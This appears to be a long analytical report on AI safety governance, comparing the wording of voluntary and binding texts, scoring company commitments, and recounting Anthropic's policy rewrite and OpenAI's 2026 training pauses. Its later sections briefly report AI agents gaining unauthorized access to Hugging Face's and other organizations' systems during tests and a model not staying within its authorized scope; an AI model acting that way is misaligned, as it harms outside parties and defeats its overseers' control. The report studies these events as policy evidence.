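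Two subjects that the documents rarely discussed show how much the debate has changed. Artificial general intelligence and existential threats were among the least discussed of the 25 topics, and the documents that raised them mostly dismissed them as uncertain or unrealistic. The researchers also considered recording whether each document proposed monitoring, and whether the monitor would be inside or outside the organization, but they dropped the idea because hardly any document discussed it. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of six AI companies had signed a text that included an outside auditor, and Illinois had required the largest developers to have one.

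### Where the strong verbs appear

The kind of author predicted a document's topics, at least before 2020. Schiff and colleagues did not measure how strongly the documents were worded, and there is less evidence on that.

*Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, comes closest to measuring how documents word their demands. It released a collection of 436 charters and manifestos, chosen from 730 documents listed in earlier surveys. The collection includes texts that prescribe how AI should be, but excludes binding documents and technical standards. Software split the texts into 40-word segments and sorted them by shared vocabulary into six groups: two on technical matters, two on laws and policies, one on business and one too generic to label. Descriptive words such as "used" and "often" were more common in the technical passages, while "must"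 and "shall" were more common in the regulatory ones.

The collection excludes binding texts, so the strongest verbs evidently occur quite often in documents with no legal force. This supports few conclusions about authors, however, because the software grouped passages by subject, and a company's charter can contain a passage about regulation. The software also cannot distinguish a demand from a report of someone else's demand. A charter may, for example, use "must" only to explain what European data protection law requires of companies.

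Gornet and colleagues first removed very common English words from the texts, using a standard list from a software library called NLTK. The list includes "should" and "will", probably the two verbs a voluntary charter is most likely to use, so the study cannot compare them with "must" and "shall". "May" remained and was the twelfth most frequent term, with 11,234 occurrences, but the count does not distinguish the "may" that gives permission from the one in "AI may cause harm".

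In an ongoing study, *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, Lee (2026) plans to split the governance documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into sentences and clauses and record whether the grammar makes the company, the user, the AI system or nobody in particular responsible. She also plans to identify the hedges, conditions and passive constructions that blur responsibility, and to check whether they vary with the document's type, its date and the company's business model. Language models will help to label the text, and people will interpret the patterns. Lee's report of September 2026 describes this method and gives no results. The results will allow comparisons among the four companies but not between companies and governments.

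Lee is right to look beyond the verb, because the conditions around it can change what a duty requires. Lawniczak, whose classification of the verbs in the EU's AI Act appeared earlier, read the act several times and sorted its clauses with mind maps and tables, without counting words. Many of the act's duties turned out to depend on what somebody believes. An importer "shall not" put a high-risk system on the market where it "has sufficient reason to consider" that the system breaks the rules. A neighboring clause requires importers to verify that a system conforms before they sell it, so they can't avoid the duty by not looking. Other duties have exceptions. For example, the act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, unless the use is "strictly necessary" for one of several listed purposes.

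Lawniczak also translated parts of the act into formal logic so that software could check whether a conclusion follows from the rules. This worked well for the outright bans. Clauses in which one duty arises from the breach of another needed a richer system, because the most widely studied logic of obligation produces contradictions in such cases. Specifying who has to act made the translation harder still, and in one version the software could not confirm that the rules were consistent. A single "shall" may thus come with an actor, a belief, a deadline and an exception, so counting the word would be a poor measure of how strict the act is.

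### One duty in four wordings

Because there is so little evidence on the strength of demands in general, this section looks closely at one, the duty to have an outsider check a developer's safety work.

The White House accord is hard to classify by its verbs. In the passages that appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the layers of control begin with the bare verbs "Implement", "Empower" and "Designate". These could be commands or items on a list of plans, so anyone who paraphrases them has to add an auxiliary verb. This may partly explain why news reports disagreed over whether companies "should" or "must" act. The accord's clearest promise comes near the end, where the signers declare that their companies "are committed to doing this".

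The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* words its demands more uniformly. Its commitments, as listed in a web version published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, use the formula "Signatories commit to". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter as independent experts. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix requires signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The last exemption could matter a good deal if few evaluators are qualified.

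The first draft of the EU code was vaguer than the final version. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the draft's commitment that signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". ISO's drafters must keep words like "sufficient" out of requirements. The final code instead gives companies specific exceptions, and an official can at least check whether one applies.

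The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses outside review in two ways. First, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" a list of subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The statutory "shall" requires the developer to write this description and keep to it, but the developer decides how often outsiders come in and what they see. Second, the act directly requires the developer to hire an auditor every year.

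| Text | Verb | Who is addressed | Precision | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | "are committed to doing this" | The six signing companies | Low: no qualifications or methods for the auditor | Each company's own board committee, with no outside authority |
| Company framework, as the Illinois act requires it | "describes how" the developer "approaches" outside assessment | The large developer, which writes its own terms | As high or low as the company chooses | An auditor checks whether the company follows its text; the state can enforce it |
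| EU code of practice | "Signatories commit to" | Companies that sign | Fairly high: outsiders must test the model, with two exemptions | The EU's AI Office |
| Audit clause of the Illinois act | "shall annually retain a third party" | Every large developer, willing or not | High on timing, independence and the report; lower on method | The auditor reports; only the state attorney general can bring a case |

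The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the attorney general's role as exclusive. In the EU, the Future of Life Institute's version of the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations under the AI Act.

The audit clause is the only text in the table that defines auditor independence. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The accord also describes its auditor as "independent", but the National Law Review found no standards of independence in the text and no duty to publish the auditor's reports.

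Even this statute mixes strong and weak language. A developer "is encouraged, but not required" to make its disclosures match or exceed industry best practice, which is a recommendation inside a binding law. The statute also contains the kind of passive that interests Lee. The auditor "shall be granted access" to the necessary materials, but the clause does not name who must grant it, whereas the developer "shall grant" state officials access to the audit report. The difference probably matters little here, because in practice the developer holds the materials. In a looser text, such a passive could give an auditor a right to access without giving anyone the duty to provide it.

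The documents give outsiders different jobs, and this matters more than the choice of verbs. The strongest verb in the table does not necessarily lead to the most searching test. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides how they should operate. Evaluators under the EU code test the model itself. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks, which includes the company's duty to follow its own framework. If that framework sets a very high threshold for danger, a company could follow it, pass the audit and still release a model that an EU evaluator would find alarming.

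The voluntary text may also shape the binding one. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and frameworks must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". An Illinois auditor could therefore judge developers by the best practices that the accord's signers agreed to draw up together, although no legislature will have voted for them.

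Readers cannot predict what companies will do from any of these wordings. The Illinois audit duty does not begin until January 1, 2028, so despite the word "shall", no company has to hire an auditor under it yet, while a signer of the accord could bring one in this month. Even after that date, the wording will not show whether the attorney general enforces the duty or whether companies follow a "should". Schiff and colleagues made a similar point about their set of 112 documents, which excluded internal policies, working groups and software tools that might have shown an organization's real priorities more clearly.

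## Scoring companies against their voluntary promises

Several groups of researchers have compared what AI companies promised with what they did. They mainly used eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Outsiders mostly see only what a company publishes about its safety work, which limits every score that follows.

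### From eight promises to 30 questions

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept these promises. The commitments do not define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One commitment, which covers trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children in a single sentence, became four questions.

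With 16 companies, this made 480 questions. For each, the researchers looked for documents the company had published by December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people choosing 0 or 1 at random would have agreed on about half, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement.

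The companies scored 53 percent on average. The table shows the average for each commitment and the points that the highest and lowest scorers earned.

| Commitment | Questions | Average | OpenAI's points | Apple's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack models to find their flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 3 | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 4 | 1 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% | 2 | 0 |
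| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 | 0 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 4 | 0 |
| Report publicly on models and their risks | 7 | 64% | 5 | 1 |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 3 | 2 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 53% | 25 (83%) | 4 (13%) |

The paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score for model weights, which affects the average. The average is 17 percent if Palantir scores zero, as in the abstract, and 23 percent if it gets full marks, as in the detailed results.

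Apple scored four points out of 30, or 13.3 percent. It earned one point for sharing information, because it had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and one for reporting what its models can do. The other two were for publishing papers on AI safety and on privacy.

Some of Apple's zeros were close calls. Apple described red-teaming its models but did not say which risks the testing covered. It also published results on how its models handled adversarial prompts but got no point for reporting safety evaluations, and the note beside that zero gives no reason. Cohere lost the same point because its evaluations left out severe risks, so perhaps Apple's did too. With both points, Apple would have scored 20 percent and still come last. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had had at least 15.

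OpenAI lost five points, one each for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting the model's appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. No company earned the last of these points.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, took the top six places. They averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. The two comparisons group the companies almost identically, because the July signers were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, so signing early probably mattered little in itself.

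Forum membership could also earn a company two of the 30 points directly, because Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a place where companies share information about risks. This could account for up to 7 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and non-members. They suspect that the early signers' businesses fitted the commitments better.

### Problems with the scores

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke a promise. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting was a promise to publish anything. The other seven account for 23 of the 30 questions, and a company could score zero on all 23 despite keeping its promises if it didn't make its actions public.

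This problem is worst for model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weights are among developers' most valuable trade secrets, so developers have commercial reasons to guard them regardless of what they promised the White House, and a detailed account of their defenses could help a thief. The commitment also made little sense for signers that mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues respond that, for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company met it with public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show how good their security is.

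The scores can also be too generous. The researchers took companies' own statements as evidence, and they gave full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images to companies whose models produce neither. Eight companies gained four points each from this. Leaving out those points and the questions behind them lowers the share of points the companies earned from 53 to 50 percent.

Vague promises made the scoring harder still, because they may be very easy or very hard to keep depending on how the scorer reads them. Eleven companies earned the point for protecting children. Meta earned it by working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The promise to empower trust and safety teams appears in the same sentence as the promise to protect children, but for that point the researchers wanted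 evidence that a team had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection provided it.

The scope of the promises is uncertain. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any released at the time. On a literal reading, a company that signed but never built such a model kept its promise without having to do anything. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model anyway, which seems closer to what the public thought the companies had promised.

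The most serious limitation is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge. The researchers did not score any companies that had refused to sign, and they did not score the signers separately for the period before they signed. Their automated searches covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did months before it signed. A developer launching a new model would describe its capabilities with or without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signers should report within six months what they did about each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

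### What the Seoul signers published

Sixteen companies signed the more demanding Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

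Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signers had fallen short of some part of the promise by the deadline, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Eight of the 20 signers had not published one, including Mistral, Inflection and all three Chinese signers.

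The contents of the twelve frameworks are harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100 percent. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

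Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a good deal by using provisions that others have already written.

These low scores do not show that companies broke their Seoul promises, because those promises did not include matching the nuclear industry. A few of the criteria, however, bear directly on what the companies promised. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. A promise to stop at a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Most companies also used discretionary language about significant steps such as pausing development.

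Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of each framework, so a detailed document would score well even if the company ignored it, and strict internal practices would not make up for a short document. They mention that xAI's framework had committed it to sharing test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

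The scorers also had interests of their own. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment, so the group was measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. The group does disclose its work for G42, and it publishes its reasons for all 780 scores so readers can check them.

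### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on the American scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

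Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. The three companies that failed were xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

The letter grades look more precise than the method allows. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the table of grades and as a C+ in the text. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. That difference of 0.03 means almost nothing when each expert uses different weights. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously, although the institute had meanwhile added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and xAI had not returned the survey.

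The index grades safety practice in general, and promises are only one part of it. A company sometimes gets credit just for making a promise. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral both signed commitments in Seoul and still had no framework two years later, but signing slightly raised their grades for safety frameworks. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

The institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and it includes some of its own policy views among the indicators. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to sign that statement. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. Two panel members also seem unlikely to grade leniently on catastrophic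 risks. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

Mistral complained to AFP that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute had conceded in July 2025 that it graded companies on norms such as self-governance, which are less prominent in China, where companies already face binding rules on AI. It now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation.

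### Where the scores agree

The next table shows all three sets of scores for ten companies. The percentages and grades measure different things, so only the companies' rankings can be compared across columns.

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
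| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | 0.33 |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in every column, and the order below them is similar across columns. The main exception is Meta, whose framework narrowly outscored Google DeepMind's because it described concrete threat scenarios and relied less on discretionary wording.

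The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three groups of graders relied mostly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly with all three. It is also weaker because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. None of the graders could see how well companies protect their model weights, and the Future of Life Institute did not try to grade this because companies rarely disclose it.

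All the graders found little independent checking. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements letting the US government test their models. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some outside testers are paid by the developer whose model they test.

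### Whether companies keep the easy promises

If companies mainly keep promises that cost little or help them sell products, scores should vary within a single commitment. The commitment on public reporting is the best test of this, because all seven of its questions are about publication, so a low score cannot mean that a company kept the promise in private. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Fifteen listed uses they consider inappropriate or forbid. But only five reported safety evaluations to the researchers' standard, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Those tests cost money to run, and the results can make a product look worse.

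Information sharing shows a similar pattern. Every company earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but only two gave the government early access to their models. The AI Safety Index likewise found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Such trials need many participants and may produce results the company would not welcome.

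In the companies' safety frameworks, the gap between the best existing provisions and the typical company was widest in governance. A company that copied the best provisions would score 75 percent there, while the median was 20 percent. Governance includes measures such as appointing a senior risk officer and having audits. Other industries have used these for decades, so lack of technical knowledge is a poor excuse for leaving them out. A more likely reason is that they would give somebody the power to challenge management's decisions, though the scores are not enough to prove this.

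Cost only partly explains the scores. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though this would be cheap for companies of this size and good for their image. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is also fairly cheap. Marking AI-generated content takes substantial engineering and brings in little obvious revenue, but the eight companies whose models make audio or images averaged 84 percent on it. Six of those eight help steer the coalition behind the industry's main labeling standard. With a shared standard, each company knows what to build and can more easily see whether rivals are doing the same.

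## What companies did when voluntary promises became costly

The scorecards mostly tested promises that were fairly easy to keep. A safety promise matters most when keeping it would delay a product or let a rival get ahead, and several companies faced that prospect in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its promise before keeping it had led to either outcome. OpenAI stopped some of its training after its AI agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. Six companies then signed the White House accord, whose first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026.

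### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no other company had a safety framework of this kind. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outruns the safeguards.

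The policy first required something substantial of Anthropic in May 2025, when the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards against the misuse of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. To meet that standard, it built classifiers, programs that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to do this work and that the cost was reasonable. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist, so the promise had some effect.

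Anthropic also changed its promise when it became hard to keep. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy allowed six months. It argued that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that writes and interprets its own rules can always comply by changing them.

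The next safety level looked likely to cost Anthropic far more, and the company was finding it hard to tell when that level would apply. Its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The models' ability to do AI research was just as hard to judge. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

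That change was part of version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organization GovAI, compares that version with the earlier text. The table lists the main differences.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model whose safeguards are not ready | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | No general promise to pause; delays promised in two scenarios |
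| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection of model weights from hostile states | A company commitment for a later safety level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Lower threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
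| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and public goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could at similar cost, though that effort would not necessarily include delaying a model.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the two scenarios in which the company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards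 are worse than theirs. The appendix does not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless or secretive. In terms of the race game, Anthropic promises to be careful when its rivals demonstrably are. If every developer adopted the same appendix, each could wait for evidence about the others before delaying.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

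Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of the later safeguards. A report by RAND, a research institute, had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

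Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to become a burden, but acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Nobody knows whether it would have paused in that situation, though Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They also report a second justification for the withdrawal, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

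Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. The pledge had always had an escape clause, but the clause changed considerably. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a company would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless others do not delay". That criticism seems fair for the 2023 text but less so for the 2024 text.

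Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. But Williams and Freund prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company would not have followed, and they value the new reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

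Their preference is reasonable as advice to Anthropic. But the episode is evidence against relying on one company's voluntary pledge instead of binding rules, because the company that invented this kind of framework concluded that it could not keep the most demanding part alone. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, perhaps through national regulation. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should in that case campaign harder for such regulation.

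Anthropic lost some trust over the rewrite and made several changes afterwards. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though it was not required to. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the July edition, Anthropic still refuses to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

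### OpenAI's pauses and the release it called off

In Seoul, OpenAI had promised to hold back any model whose severe risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. The highest risk level in its safety framework is "Critical". In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

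The pauses began the next month. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18 it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks as it prepared them for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

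No statute required any of this, and idle training runs set a developer back against its rivals. Still, the setback was limited. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause in training.

The September pause was broader. By September 25 OpenAI had stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models in which the models could operate software tools, and it promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It then made its most expensive decision and shelved, at least for a time, the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

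This is evidence that a developer can hold back without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that the company's earlier promises restrained it. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident and that the company had ignored them. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without the appropriate security checks. OpenAI was bound by the same Seoul promise before and after July, but in the meantime the company and everyone else had learned something alarming about its models.

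### The White House accord and its deadlines

By late September the incidents had also become a problem for governments. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during tests that summer, and some of the targeted organizations never noticed, according to PYMNTS. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The US government asked for less, inviting developers to give it early access to new models under an executive order that Trump signed in June. The order's voluntary review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

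In the accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord carries no penalties, but it leaves room for a later law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." National Law Review considers that sentence the most interesting in the document. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was "a start".

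The accord also lacked firm deadlines (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). The companies agreed on some deadlines on December 3, 65 days after the signing, at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force. Reports of that meeting list SpaceX in place of xAI. The next table shows the dates beside the layers and quotes the White House statement as CNA reported it.

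| Layer | Purpose in the accord | Step set on December 3 | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process for putting controls in place | December 31, 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Internal controls | As above | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | "committed to" |
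| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team | December 31, 2026 | "agreed to" |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor | December 31, 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Meet to review compliance with the accord | January 31, 2027 | "will aim to" |

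The board review is thus an aim, while the other steps are commitments. A company whose committee first meets in March would miss the target without breaking a commitment. Several news reports did not make this distinction. The News International wrote that the companies "must" have their board committees meet by January 31. A Chinese report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), described the creation of the committees by that date as a promise. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* kept the weaker wording.

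Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting made the accord more precise. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, while the September text gave no way to tell when a signer was late. The meeting did not add legal force or an outside judge.

The deadlines are also easier to meet than they first appear. The companies have to hire auditors by December 31, but the minimum standards for the controls they will examine are not due until a month later, and none of the reported deadlines is for a completed audit. Folha de Pernambuco reports that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for the audits and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. IT之家, citing Semafor, adds that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor had not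 yet been fully defined.

The companies have a reason to show some progress by the end of January. On October 4 Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, the day after the companies' last deadline. Reports of the meeting appeared on December 3 and 4, before any of the deadlines, so it was too early to judge compliance.

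### Conscience, reputation and fear of law

OpenAI's managers may have held back because they thought continuing would be wrong. They may have feared another incident would drive away customers and investors, or bring lawsuits and new laws. In the weeks after a public incident, all of these motives lead to the same visible pause and promise of better safeguards.

There is some direct evidence that fear of legal restrictions leads AI companies to cooperate. In May, before the incidents, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with a new White House effort on frontier models. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The sources were anonymous, and they were describing talks with officials, which demand much less of a company than halting a training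 run.

By late September a new federal statute was unlikely, since Trump opposed one and Congress was deadlocked. OpenAI paused anyway, which is weak evidence that it was not trying to prevent legislation. It may still have feared liability under existing law, which can give a company a reason to pause even when no law requires it to. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, under a state law on computer access. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

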